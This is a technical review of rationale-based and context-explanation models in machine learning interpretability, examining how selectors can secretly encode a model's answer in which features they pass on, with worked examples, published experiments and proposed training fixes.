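| no | no | positive | pneumonia | height: not tall |
| no | yes | negative | cold | hair: dark |
| no | yes | positive | pneumonia | height: not tall |
| yes | no | negative | cold | hair: not dark |
| yes | no | positive | pneumonia | height: tall |
| yes | yes | negative | cold | hair: dark |
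| yes | yes | positive | pneumonia | height: tall |

Half of the tall patients have pneumonia, so P(pneumonia | tall) = 0.5. But all patients whose rationale is "tall" have it, so P(pneumonia | tall, selector chose height) = 1. The predictor can diagnose every patient correctly by checking which fact it received, and replacing every value with a coin flip would not change its accuracy.

An honest selector could always pass on the test result, which is also a single fact and also gives perfect accuracy. The joint training objective scores the two selectors equally, because they have the same accuracy and length. It gives a better score to a third selector, which passes on the height for pneumonia and nothing for a cold. This selector passes on half a fact per patient on average and is just as accurate.

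Puli and colleagues study a version of the troponin problem that also has three features, a, b and c, which are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. If c = 1, the label agrees with a in 90% of cases, and if c = 0, it agrees with b in 90% of cases. The selector passes on a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never c itself. Among all inputs with a = 1, the label is 1 in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of cases, because a is relevant only half of the time. Among the inputs with a = 1 where the selector chose a, the label is 1 in 90% of cases. The value of a accounts for the rise from 50% to 70%, and the hidden value of c accounts for the other 20 points.

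The selector can also encode its answer in a word that seems to express that answer. In another of their examples, a reviewer writes that the day was terrible but the movie was "not great". The selector infers from "not great" that the review is negative, then selects "terrible" because that word is generally the stronger sign of a bad review. A reader would see a convincing negative word that describes the day, not the film.

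If a selector doesn't encode, the two sides of the formula are equal, and the predictor can't do better than the selected values allow. High accuracy then shows that those values are informative. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". A selector that picks the same features for every input always has this property, because its choice carries no information about the input.

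The label y in the definition can be either the true label or a model's output, depending on whether the rationale is meant to explain the data or the model. According to Puli and colleagues, researchers often confuse these two aims.

### Leakage about labels and about other features

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, arrived at nearly the same condition independently. Their term for encoding is label leakage: knowing that the selector made this choice changes the probability of a label, compared with knowing only the selected values. They add a second condition for the features that the selector left out. Feature leakage occurs if

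P(unselected values | selected values, selector's choice) ≠ P(unselected values | selected values).

Their example has two coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the label is their sum. Seeing only one coin should not be enough to give the sum reliably. But suppose the selector passes on the first coin for (1, 1), the second coin for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). If the predictor receives a 1 from the first coin, both coins are 1. A 1 from the second coin means the first is 0, a 0 from the second coin means the first is 1, and an empty rationale means both are 0. The predictor can therefore reconstruct both coins and their sum every time, although it receives an average of only 0.75 of the two values.

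Feature leakage can also occur without label leakage. A selector might always pass on the one feature that determines the label, and add a second feature only when an irrelevant third feature is high. Whether the second feature is included gives no information about the label, but it does indicate whether the third feature is high, even though the user believes the selector excluded that feature.

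Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values inside that selection. Formally, for any two possible inputs x and x′,

if m ⊙ x = m′ ⊙ x′ with m = m′, then selector(m | x) = selector(m | x′),

where selector(m | x) is the probability of choosing the mask m for the input x. In the film review, replacing "drags" with "sparkles" would have to leave the probability of selecting "acting", "superb" and "moved" exactly as it was.

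Rationale models would need to meet this condition to extend the exclusion guarantee from the predictor to the whole model. If a selector met it, unselected words could not influence the answer by changing the mask.

The condition is very hard to meet, though. A selector that picks the three most positive words of a review fails it, because replacing "drags" with "wonderful" might push out one of the three. Any rule that ranks the words of a text against each other also fails, including FRESH's rule of keeping the top 20%, because a reader who sees the selected words can always infer that the rest scored lower. Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that no existing method they know of meets the condition.

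They do prove that it can be met. Their method reveals features step by step, bases each choice only on the values already revealed, and never hides a feature once revealed. In the troponin example, it could reveal every patient's troponin first, then use it to choose between the heart scan and the X-ray, and the troponin would remain visible in the rationale. They conjecture that no other kind of method can avoid leakage when every combination of feature values is possible. This would be a heavy restriction for text. The first choice can't depend on the review at all, so the selector couldn't start with "superb" in one review and "moved" in another. Much of the appeal of rationale models is that the selector reads everything and picks out the best parts, but such a selector will nearly always leak something.

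The amount of encoding therefore matters more than whether there is any. Puli and colleagues measure it as the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected values. In the pneumonia example this is one bit, which is all the information there is about the diagnosis. In their example with a, b and c it is about 0.15 bits. Both selectors meet the definition of encoding, but a user of the second would still learn something true about why the model gave its answer.

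### A separate set of weights for each answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* notes that a network that generates the parameters of a linear model for each input could encode the answer in those parameters, just as a selector can in its mask. A CEN is such a network. Al-Shedivat and colleagues warn that when the context predicts the answer well, a powerful encoder may learn to produce one set of weights, θ₀, whenever the answer is 0 and another, θ₁, whenever it is 1. The attributes then make no difference, even though the model still multiplies them by their weights and adds up the results.

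The invented households in Uganda show how such a model could look sensible. A linear model usually includes an intercept, a constant added to the score whatever the attributes are. Suppose the encoder identifies a poor district from the satellite image and outputs an intercept of 5, with weights of 2 for unburnt brick walls and −1 for reliable water. For a wealthier district, it outputs an intercept of −5 with the same weights. Every possible household in the poor district then scores between 4 and 7, so its probability of being poor is at least 98%. In the wealthier district, scores lie between −6 and −3, and the probability is at most 5%. A user who read only the weights would find them plausible and might wrongly believe that brick walls and water had determined the prediction.

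A context encoder limited to a small dictionary of atoms can still decide the answer alone. Choosing one of 16 atoms can convey up to 4 bits, and two atoms are enough for a yes-or-no answer. The risk is highest when the attributes come from the context itself, as the words and topics of a film review do, because the encoder then already has all the information in the attributes.

The definition of encoding needs adjusting for CENs, because a CEN is supposed to let the context change the meaning of the attributes. Knowing θ should therefore normally alter the probability of the answer for given attributes. The satellite image resembles troponin in that it determines how much the other variables count. A sensible test for a CEN has to be more lenient and check whether the attributes still contribute anything once θ is known.

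### Penalising weights that give away the answer

If the weights θ alone determine the answer Y, the conditional entropy H(Y|θ) is close to zero. To discourage this, Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed adding a term to the training objective that rewards a high H(Y|θ).

To estimate it, the method takes a batch of training cases. It applies the weights generated for case i to the attributes of every case in the batch, and averages the resulting probabilities for each answer y. With p̄ᵢ(y) for this average, the estimate is

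H(Y|θ) ≈ −average over i of Σ P(y | xᵢ, θᵢ) · log₂ p̄ᵢ(y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) In effect, the method gives each household the survey answers of other households and checks whether the model's output changes.

Suppose a batch has one household of each of the four possible types, with or without brick walls and with or without reliable water. With the intercept of 5, the four probabilities of being poor average 99.3%, and the entropy is only 0.06 bits. With the same weights but no intercept, the probabilities are 50%, 88%, 27% and 73%, which average 60%, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The added term therefore pushes the encoder away from the large intercept.

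Al-Shedivat and colleagues illustrate the effect on a small artificial dataset with two attributes and a context, in which the context alone separates the two classes perfectly. A CEN with two atoms can choose between two linear models. Without the entropy term, it used each model for points of a single class, so the models' boundaries between the classes were meaningless. With the term, it learned two boundaries that each separated the classes within its own context. The attributes in this dataset made such boundaries possible, but real attributes may not.

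Exchanging attributes between households also biases the estimate, because it treats the survey answers as unrelated to the satellite images. Brick walls and water supplies clearly differ between town and country. Suppose a rural model classifies nearly every rural household as poor because of its survey answers. The same model would give varied results with survey answers from city households. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can therefore exceed the entropy of the model's answers but not fall below it, which makes the weights look less revealing than they are.

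The term can also penalise sound weights. If 95% of households in a region are poor, knowing that the model uses that region's weights leaves little uncertainty about whether a household is poor, even if the model correctly identifies the other 5% from their survey answers.

### A lower bound on what the attributes contribute

Proposition 4 in the paper turns the idea into a guarantee. Suppose that a CEN with linear explanations is right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and that H(Y|θ) is at least δ. Then the accuracy with weights and attributes exceeds the accuracy with the weights alone by at least

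(δ − 1) / log|Y| − ε,

where |Y| is the number of classes.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which says that nobody can guess an answer reliably if a lot of uncertainty about it remains. Let e be the error rate of somebody who guesses from θ alone, and H(e) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. Then

H(e) + e · log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(Y|θ) ≥ δ.

Since H(e) is at most one bit, replacing it with 1 and |Y| − 1 with |Y| gives e ≥ (δ − 1) / log₂|Y|. A guess from the weights is therefore wrong at least this often, and the full model is wrong at most ε of the time. The attributes account for the difference between the two error rates.

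Al-Shedivat and colleagues do not work the bound out for particular numbers next to the proposition; the calculations from here on are not theirs. With ten classes, δ = 3 bits and ε = 0.05, the bound is

(3 − 1) / 3.32 − 0.05 ≈ 0.55.

The attributes would have to account for at least 55 percentage points of the accuracy. Solving Fano's inequality without the simplifications raises this minimum to about 60.

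With two classes, however, the bound guarantees nothing. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is at most one bit, so δ − 1 is at most zero and the bound is at most −ε, which allows attributes that contribute nothing. This affects the poverty classification and the film reviews, which both have two classes, as do many of the medical and legal decisions for which people most want explanations.

### What the poverty entropies imply

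For two classes, Fano's inequality is still useful without the simplifications. It reduces to H(e) ≥ H(Y|θ) because log₂(2 − 1) = 0. The trained Uganda model used two linear models, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues report an approximate conditional entropy of 77% for one and 72% for the other. They cite these values and the high accuracy as reasons for confidence in the explanations.

The percentages make sense as fractions of one bit, the maximum entropy for two classes. An entropy of 0.77 bits corresponds to an error rate of 22.5%, and 0.72 bits to 19.9%. Someone who knew only which of the two models the encoder had chosen could therefore be right in 77.5% of cases for one model and 80.1% for the other, by always naming the more common class for that model.

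| | Entropy | Accuracy from the choice of model alone |
|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.77 bits | up to 77.5% |
| Second linear model | 0.72 bits | up to 80.1% |
| Whole CEN, with survey answers | | 81.5% |

On this reading, the survey answers added between 1.4 and 4 percentage points, or about two to six of the 142 test cases. The 81.5% accuracy has a sampling error of about 3.3 points, so the entropies are compatible with attributes that contributed almost nothing. The entropy curve is very flat near its maximum, so even an entropy of 0.77 bits can accompany a small contribution. To guarantee a contribution of 20 points at this level of accuracy, the entropy would have to be about 0.96 bits.

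That reading is doubtful because it treats the entropies as facts about the true labels, whereas the estimator of Al-Shedivat and colleagues uses the model's own predictions. If the encoder's choice predicted poverty with 77% to 80% accuracy, the images alone would be enough to reach that accuracy, yet a linear model on the image features got only 62.5% right. That model may have done badly because it had thousands of image features and only 500 training cases. But the gap makes it at least as likely that the survey answers contributed much more than a few points and that the entropies are a poor measure of their contribution.

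A more direct test would be to shuffle the survey answers among the test households, keep the images in place, and measure how far accuracy falls. The experiments with noisy attributes on digits and film reviews were close to this test, and errors rose. For the poverty model, the published figures don't show how much of the decision was already determined by the encoder's choice between the urban and rural weights.

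## Do trained text classifiers pass the answer through the selection?

Joint training often rewards a model for encoding the answer in its selection, and it produced such a code with images of digits. Tests on trained models are needed to show whether text classifiers also learn one, and how often.

### Predicting the decision from the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg trained rationale models on six text collections and kept only the masks, without the words. They then trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from its mask of zeros and ones. The table gives the percentage of decisions this network predicted correctly. A dash means they report no result for that combination because training did not converge.

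| Collection | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Discussion-group posts | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

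The model of Lei and colleagues on IMDB has the highest figure above chance, 69.1%. If the model gave both answers equally often, this means the mask contained at least 0.11 bits of information about the decision, out of a possible one bit. A crude code, such as selecting one word for positive and two for negative, would have made nearly every decision predictable from the mask.

In a second test, Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in punctuation and capital letters. They reduced each rationale to ten numbers, including its length and its counts of commas, full stops, dashes, brackets and capital letters. A small network then predicted the model's decision from these numbers. For comparison, they repeated the test with the same numbers from the full text.

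| Collection | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| Discussion-group posts | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Electronics reviews | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |

Counts from the rationales predicted the decision better than counts from the full text in every case, even though the rationales contain only part of the text. The gains were small, about 1 to 7 percentage points.

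Both test results can be partly explained without the classifier passing the answer through the selection. A mask has one digit per word, so it also gives the document's length, which may be related to the topic. Length could matter a lot for news, where the ten counts from the full text, including its length, predicted 41.4% of decisions, as much as the mask of Lei and colleagues' model did. It matters much less for IMDB, where the same counts were hardly better than guessing.

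FRESH provides a rough control because its two parts never train together. Its masks predicted decisions better than chance on all six collections. The jointly trained model exceeded FRESH by 15 points on IMDB but by only 2 on electronics reviews, and FRESH had the higher figure on medical trials and discussion-group posts. So a jointly learned code isn't needed to explain most of the above-chance results, though IMDB is the clearest exception.

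Even there, a selector that doesn't encode the answer could produce the pattern. Suppose it marks every word of praise or criticism, and positive reviews contain more such words. The number of ones in the mask then predicts the answer, although the predictor may use only the words. A selector encodes the answer only if its choice of words gives information about the answer beyond what the words themselves give. A test that discards the words can't measure this. The test can also miss a selector that does encode the answer. For example, the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues could pick its three words from much the same positions for either answer.

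The results therefore support Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that the predictor isn't guaranteed to ignore such signals, but they don't show that any of these models used a code.

### A hyphen for a negative review

Published examples give more direct evidence that the two networks can settle on meaningless selections that still lead to correct answers, a problem researchers call degeneration. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues traced part of this problem to the lack of any control over the information that a selector leaves out.

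*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a beer review in which the reviewer found the smell poor: "stale cereal grains dominate". A model of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced correctly classified the review as negative for smell, but its whole rationale was a hyphen. The reviewer had used hyphens to separate the notes on appearance, smell, taste and so on, so they had nothing to do with how the beer smelled.

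Liu and colleagues attribute this to an accident early in training. An untrained selector picks words roughly at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it passes on a hyphen from 12% of negative reviews and 8% of positive ones, with equally many reviews of each kind. Of the reviews in which the predictor receives a hyphen, 60% are then negative, so the predictor learns to treat a hyphen as mild evidence for "negative". Passing on a hyphen now lowers the loss for negative reviews and raises it for positive ones, so the selector learns to do it more often for negative reviews and less often for positive ones. If the rates move to 30% and 5%, a hyphen indicates a negative review 86% of the time, and the predictor relies on it more. The training loss then doesn't push either network towards better words.

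A code can therefore arise even where it is not the optimum the proofs describe, because imperfect training gets stuck on an early choice.

An experiment with learning rates, which set how far each training step changes a network, fits this account. Liu and colleagues kept the selector's rate at 0.0005 and measured how well the rationales matched human-marked words. The F1 score was 72.9 when the predictor's rate was 0.0001 and 50.5 when it was 0.001. A predictor that learns quickly has more opportunity to adapt to poor early selections.

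The hyphen is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such rationales are. Lei and colleagues' own model nearly always selected words from sentences about smell, so the design doesn't always fail this way. Whether it does seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

### Planting a feature the model has to use

It is hard to judge a rationale when nobody knows what the model should have selected. Three of the four critics who wrote *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* helped develop a test that avoids this problem. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) altered datasets so that an accurate model had to rely on a feature they had planted.

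They first changed the labels so that a model using only the original content could not exceed a known accuracy. They then added a feature that depended on the new label and trained a model on the altered data. If the model exceeded that accuracy, it must have used the added feature.

In a hypothetical test on film reviews, a researcher replaces the ratings with coin flips and inserts the word "indeed" into every review whose coin came up heads. No model can do better than 50% on new reviews without using that word. If a rationale model gets 95% right, its rationales should contain "indeed" wherever it occurs. If they leave it out, the selector must have detected the word and passed the answer on through its choice of other words.

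Zhou and colleagues applied the approach to rationale models, attention weights and saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its importance to the prediction. Their conditions for a correct explanation also included giving no importance to features known to have no effect. They report that these methods "mostly can't" identify the features known to matter.

That is a poor result for methods that people use to find out what a model relies on. But the summary covers three quite different families of methods, so it doesn't estimate how often a selector hides the answer. A rationale can also fail the test without concealing the planted feature, for example if it contains "indeed" along with three irrelevant words.

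### Comparing the trained predictor with an independent one

In fact-checking, the claim is a feature of this kind, and it doesn't have to be planted. A model needs the claim to determine whether a document supports it. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used this to test whether a selector can leave out the claim and still pass on the answer.

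The thesis measures the problem as a difference between two accuracies:

gap = accuracy of the paired predictor − accuracy of an independent predictor,

where both predictors read the same rationales. The paired predictor trained with the selector and may have learned a code. The independent one trained separately, on full texts, so it can only use what the words ordinarily mean. A model with a paired accuracy of 85% and an independent accuracy of 49% has a gap of 36 points.

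The experiments used FEVER, a collection of claims with Wikipedia passages that support or refute them. Holvoet balanced the training set, leaving 53,980 examples. A BERT model that read both claim and passage got 93% right on the validation data. One trained on the passages alone got 53%, so the passages alone contain little information about the answer.

The rationale model came from Paranjape and colleagues and was applied to individual words. They had always given the predictor the claim, but here the selector had to choose words from the claim and the passage together. It could pass on either 10% or 20% of the words. Both networks were BERT models, so the selector was itself capable of judging the claim.

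Holvoet trained the model in three ways. The first was ordinary joint training. The second was meant to provoke a code, by adding a penalty to the loss for each selected word of the claim:

loss = ordinary loss + number of selected words in the claim.

The third added a corrective term that penalises disagreement between the two predictors. The table shows the range of validation results across runs with different random seeds. The average gaps are taken over the individual runs.

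| Training | Share of text | Runs | Paired accuracy | Independent accuracy | Share of claim selected | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 7 | 78–87% | 49–84% | 2–90% | 21 points |
| Ordinary | 20% | 7 | 86–88% | 49–88% | 4–94% | 11 points |
| Penalty on the claim | 10% | 5 | 70–82% | 49–59% | 0–49% | 25 points |
| Penalty on the claim | 20% | 5 | 70–82% | 49% | 0–2% | 29 points |
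| Corrective term | 10% | 5 | 77–85% | 63–74% | 59–90% | 10 points |
| Corrective term | 20% | 5 | 87–89% | 79–88% | 78–99% | 3 points |

In nine of ten runs, the penalty worked as intended and the selectors passed on at most 2% of the claim, yet the models still got 70% to 82% right. Since the passage alone supports only about 53% accuracy, the selector must have used the claim and conveyed the result through the words it chose from the passage. This is clear evidence that a text model of ordinary size can learn to encode an answer in its selection.

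The ordinary runs matter more for the dispute because nothing in them pushed the selector away from the claim. In five of the fourteen runs, the independent predictor got 49% to 55% right, while the paired one got 78% to 86%. One of these models selected 2% of the claim and still had a validation accuracy of 85%. In other runs with the same data and loss, the selector chose about 90% of the claim and the two predictors nearly agreed. Only the random seed differed, and one would expect such different results if early choices lock in.

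Accuracy did little to distinguish the two outcomes. Among the models that selected 20% of the text, the one with the largest gap had a validation accuracy of 86%, compared with 88% for the best. Its accuracy fell to 77% on the test data, and that of the model that selected 2% of the claim fell from 85% to 75%. Several other models lost much less, so a learned code may transfer less well to new examples, but two runs are too few to be confident.

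### What the gap can and cannot detect

Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar inputs. The independent predictor was trained on complete texts, then tested on rationales with 80% or 90% of the words missing. Hase and colleagues found that such inputs can make a network's answers unreliable. But the same predictor reached 88% on the rationales of some models, so it could classify fragments that contained the claim. The accuracy of models that left the claim out is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on the independent predictor.

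The measure can also miss encoding. The gap would be zero for the disguised selector, because an independent predictor would also answer "positive" from three words of praise. So although a large gap indicates that the answer depends on something only the paired predictor has learned to interpret, a small gap doesn't establish that the selector merely gathered evidence.

The rationales suggest that some codes were not completely arbitrary. For the claim that the composer Harris Jayaraj is Indian, a model trained with the penalty selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the passage, along with two separator marks. Several of these words also appear in the claim. A predictor could learn that such matches usually mean "supported", and a person who knew how the selector worked might guess the same. This is still encoding, because the predictor would be using the fact that the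 selector chose these words, but the words are closer to evidence than a hyphen is.

Other rationales were much harder to interpret. For a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the model mostly selected the word "papua", which appeared six times, along with words such as "guinea" and "indonesia". Holvoet found no pattern that explained how the models encoded their answers. An attempt to identify which selected words mattered with Shapley value sampling was also inconclusive, because the method was too slow on texts of this length.

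The corrective term works by comparing the outputs of the two predictors on the same rationale. For n examples, it adds

(1/n) · Σ (output of paired predictor − output of independent predictor)²

to the loss, using the outputs before the networks convert them to probabilities. The independent predictor stays fixed, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the selector and the paired predictor. A private code makes the two predictors disagree and becomes costly.

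The smaller gaps in the table are partly to be expected, because the corrective term directly discourages the disagreement that the gap measures. (The thesis reports an average gap of 8 points for the shorter rationales, although its individual runs average 10.) The larger share of the claim in the rationales is better evidence of an improvement, because the corrective term does not involve the claim. The overlap with human-marked words is also better evidence. It rose from 0.15 to 0.21 for the shorter rationales and from 0.24 to 0.26 for the longer ones. One of the ten corrected models still had a gap of 20 points.

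Holvoet repeated the experiment on MultiRC, the reading test that Glockner and colleagues had examined. The essential part is the question with its proposed answer. When penalized for selecting it, the models selected none of it and got 58% to 60% right, compared with 74% for BERT on full texts. The gaps were only a few points. Holvoet treats accuracy above chance as a sign of encoding but reports no model trained on the passages alone on MultiRC, so this result adds little to the FEVER result.

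The thesis tested a single design, and its strongest results come from one dataset in which the claim was easy to leave out. Its five failures in fourteen runs are therefore not an estimate of how often rationale models fail in general. They do show that ordinary training can produce a hidden decision in text, which defenders had suggested might never happen.

### Networks that select part of a graph

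A graph neural network classifies objects made of connected parts, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Self-explaining versions work like rationale models, with a small part of the graph as the rationale. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, tested three such designs, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, on four datasets, one of them text.

Azzolin and colleagues use an artificial dataset that makes a hidden answer easy to recognise. Each graph has red and blue nodes, and the right answer is "positive" if there are more blue ones. Each graph also has exactly one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the answer because they are the same in every graph. But a selector can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes itself, then pass on the violet node for "positive" and the green one for "negative". Azzolin and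 colleagues prove that five published designs can reach their best possible score with this kind of scheme.

To find such cases in trained networks, they keep the explanation, remove various other parts of the graph and run the whole network again. If the explanation is enough for the answer, the answer should stay the same. The test rejects an explanation if the answer changes in any of a fixed number of trials, 50 in their main comparison. For example, if the explanation is a violet node, removing most of the blue nodes would change the answer to "negative".

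An older test can miss the problem because it removes everything outside the explanation at once. If only the green node is left, there are no red or blue nodes, so blue nodes are not in the majority. The selector picks green again, the answer stays "negative", and the explanation passes the test.

The table gives the percentage of explanations that the new test rejected. The first number in each cell is for ordinarily trained networks, and the second is for networks that Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained to give irrelevant explanations, such as background pixels or punctuation. A dash marks the two ordinary networks that they did not test because the networks' accuracy was too low.

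| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 59 / 49 | 70 / 48 | 87 / 48 |
| Handwritten digits | 2 / 100 | – / 100 | 99.5 / 100 |
| Molecules | 65 / 94 | – / 97 | 75 / 96 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0 / 62 | 50 / 49 | 4 / 54 |

In seven of the ten ordinary cases, the test rejected about half or more of the explanations. SMGNN's explanations failed almost completely on the digit task, where it highlighted background pixels but still classified 87% of the images correctly. On the same task, GSAT highlighted the digits themselves, and the test rejected only 2% of its explanations.

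The text dataset adds one isolated comma and one isolated full stop to every sentence, so their presence gives no information about sentiment. DIR reached 82.5% accuracy even though its explanations consisted of punctuation and common function words. SMGNN consistently highlighted emotional words. GSAT's perfect score on this dataset means little because it returned the whole sentence as its explanation.

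These percentages are not direct counts of hidden answers. The test rejected only 49% of explanations from the DIR network that had been trained to use punctuation, so far more than half of ordinary DIR's explanations could be irrelevant even though the test rejected 50% of them. But Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the test may also reject a sound explanation because the altered graph is unlike the network's training data. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) gives a similar warning about other tests that alter graphs.

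An explanation can also fail a test of faithfulness without hiding the answer. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks the smallest explanation sufficient for the class has no faithfulness, under a definition that requires an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. If ten patterns in a graph would each justify the answer, an explanation that shows only one is not necessary, because the other nine still justify the answer when that one is removed. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that an explanation can score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

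Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, studied a different failure. Two earlier networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, learn typical patterns for each class, but masking these patterns changed the predictions less than expected if the networks relied on them. This casts doubt on whether the patterns explain the predictions, but it is not evidence that they encode the label.

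DIR's failure on text also depended on how short its explanations had to be. DIR usually keeps 60% of the nodes, and Azzolin and colleagues reduced this to 10%. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, so a designer seeking the shortest explanation that preserved accuracy might well have chosen the setting that produced commas and full stops as explanations.

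## Can joint training be changed to prevent it?

Many researchers who accept that rationale models can fail blame the training objective and want to keep the two-part design. Ordinary joint training rewards accurate predictions and short rationales, and a selector can achieve both by encoding its own answer in what it selects. If training also rewarded something that such a code cannot provide, the selector might have to select real evidence.

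The selectors that Zheng and colleagues constructed are a demanding test of this idea. The crude one passes on one word for "positive" and two for "negative". The disguised one decides first, then passes on the three most positive or the three most negative words. We mostly have to infer whether a given repair would prevent either selector from how the repair works, because the experiments usually measure how far the rationales overlap with words that annotators marked. The usual score is F1, from 0 to 100, which combines precision (the share of selected words that annotators also marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the selector found).

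### Getting stuck on the wrong sentence

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, trace many bad rationales to a process they call interlocking. Suppose a review has two sentences and the first is more informative, but early in training the selector happens to pass only the second to the predictor. The predictor is then trained only on the second sentence. If the selector later passes it the first, the predictor predicts poorly and the loss rises, so training pushes the selector back to the second.

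They illustrate this with a small game. The table shows their numbers as losses, which both networks want to keep low.

| | Predictor specialised in sentence 1 | Predictor specialised in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector passes on sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector passes on sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Both networks would do best with sentence 1. But once they have settled on sentence 2, with a loss of 2, changing either one alone raises the loss. Changing gradually doesn't help either. If the selector selects sentence 1 two thirds of the time, both predictors have an average loss of about 7.3, so the selector would have to go through much higher losses to reach the better solution.

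Yu and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a linear function of the selection probabilities. The best achievable loss is the minimum of these functions over all predictors, so it is concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. Such a function can have many separate low points at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice.

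Attention weights avoid this under certain mathematical conditions, because the predictor always receives a little of every sentence. But they give up the exclusion guarantee, and the largest weight may fall on the less informative sentence. The method of Yu and colleagues, A2R, therefore trains two predictors. The selector gives each word a weight. One predictor reads the whole text with these weights, and the other reads only the words with the highest weights. The selector learns from

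error of the first predictor + λ · disagreement between the two predictors.

After training, A2R discards the first predictor, so the exclusion guarantee holds for the model that people use.

To test A2R, the researchers sabotaged the predictor. Before joint training on smell or palate, they trained it only on the first sentences of beer reviews, which usually describe appearance. After 20 rounds of this pretraining, ordinary joint training reached an F1 of 11.0 on smell, while A2R reached 46.3. On palate, both scored 0.6. Without sabotage, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate, but made no difference on appearance.

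A2R helps two networks leave a solution that scores poorly on the training objective. A selector with a good code already scores well, because its accuracy is high. Both of A2R's predictors train with the selector, so both can learn the code and agree with each other. A2R keeps a fixed share of the text, so the selector can't signal the answer by the number of words, but it could still take the opening words for one answer and the closing words for the other. The disguised selector would work under A2R without any change.

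### One encoder for both networks

Liu and colleagues found that the predictor tends to learn too fast from poor early selections, and in 2022 they proposed a method called FR in response. Normally the selector and the predictor each have their own encoder, which turns words into vectors, and a small final layer. FR gives them a single shared encoder, so the two parts learn at the same pace, and the encoder that reads the rationale has also learned from full texts.

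F1 on beer reviews rose from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for smell, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate. FR also withstood the sabotage that had made A2R fail, scoring 52.9 on palate after 20 rounds.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that a perfectly trained FR predictor gives the same answer for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative words. That would rule out the crude selector. They acknowledge that the analysis is about idealised models, but the proof also has two gaps:

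- It starts from the fact that adding an uninformative word to a text leaves the prediction unchanged, and concludes that the selector must have chosen the same words as before. But different rationales can lead to the same prediction.
- It then infers that the encoder's vectors are unchanged because the selector's output is. But the final layer reduces each vector to a single probability, and many different vectors give the same probability.

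A shared encoder could therefore still learn to tell one word from two. The theorem does not cover the disguised selector anyway, because the words it passes on are informative.

One of FR's published failures looks much like the disguised selector's output. The model correctly rated a hotel review as positive for cleanliness, but its rationale included words about the breakfast and the friendly staff. Liu and colleagues comment that these words are positive but have little to do with cleanliness.

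### When the loss misjudges the best words

The same group, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, returned to the problem in 2025. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, start from the criterion behind joint training, which is to find the rationale with the most information about the label. Training can't measure this directly, so it uses the predictor's loss, the cross-entropy. They split this loss into two parts:

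loss = H(Y|Z) + misfit.

H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the rationale Z is known. The misfit measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones for that rationale. As an invented example, suppose the best words leave 0.3 bits of uncertainty, but the predictor has rarely received them, so its misfit is 0.5 bits. Worse words leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty, but their misfit is only 0.1. Training then pushes the selector toward the worse words, because their total loss is 0.6 bits instead of 0.8.

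Measurements on beer reviews suggest how this happens. After about 100 rounds of training, the selections changed by only about 4% from one step to the next, or two words per review at most, so the predictor was trained on a very narrow range of rationales. On hotel reviews, trained predictors were sometimes much less accurate when given the words annotators had marked than when given the words their own selector chose.

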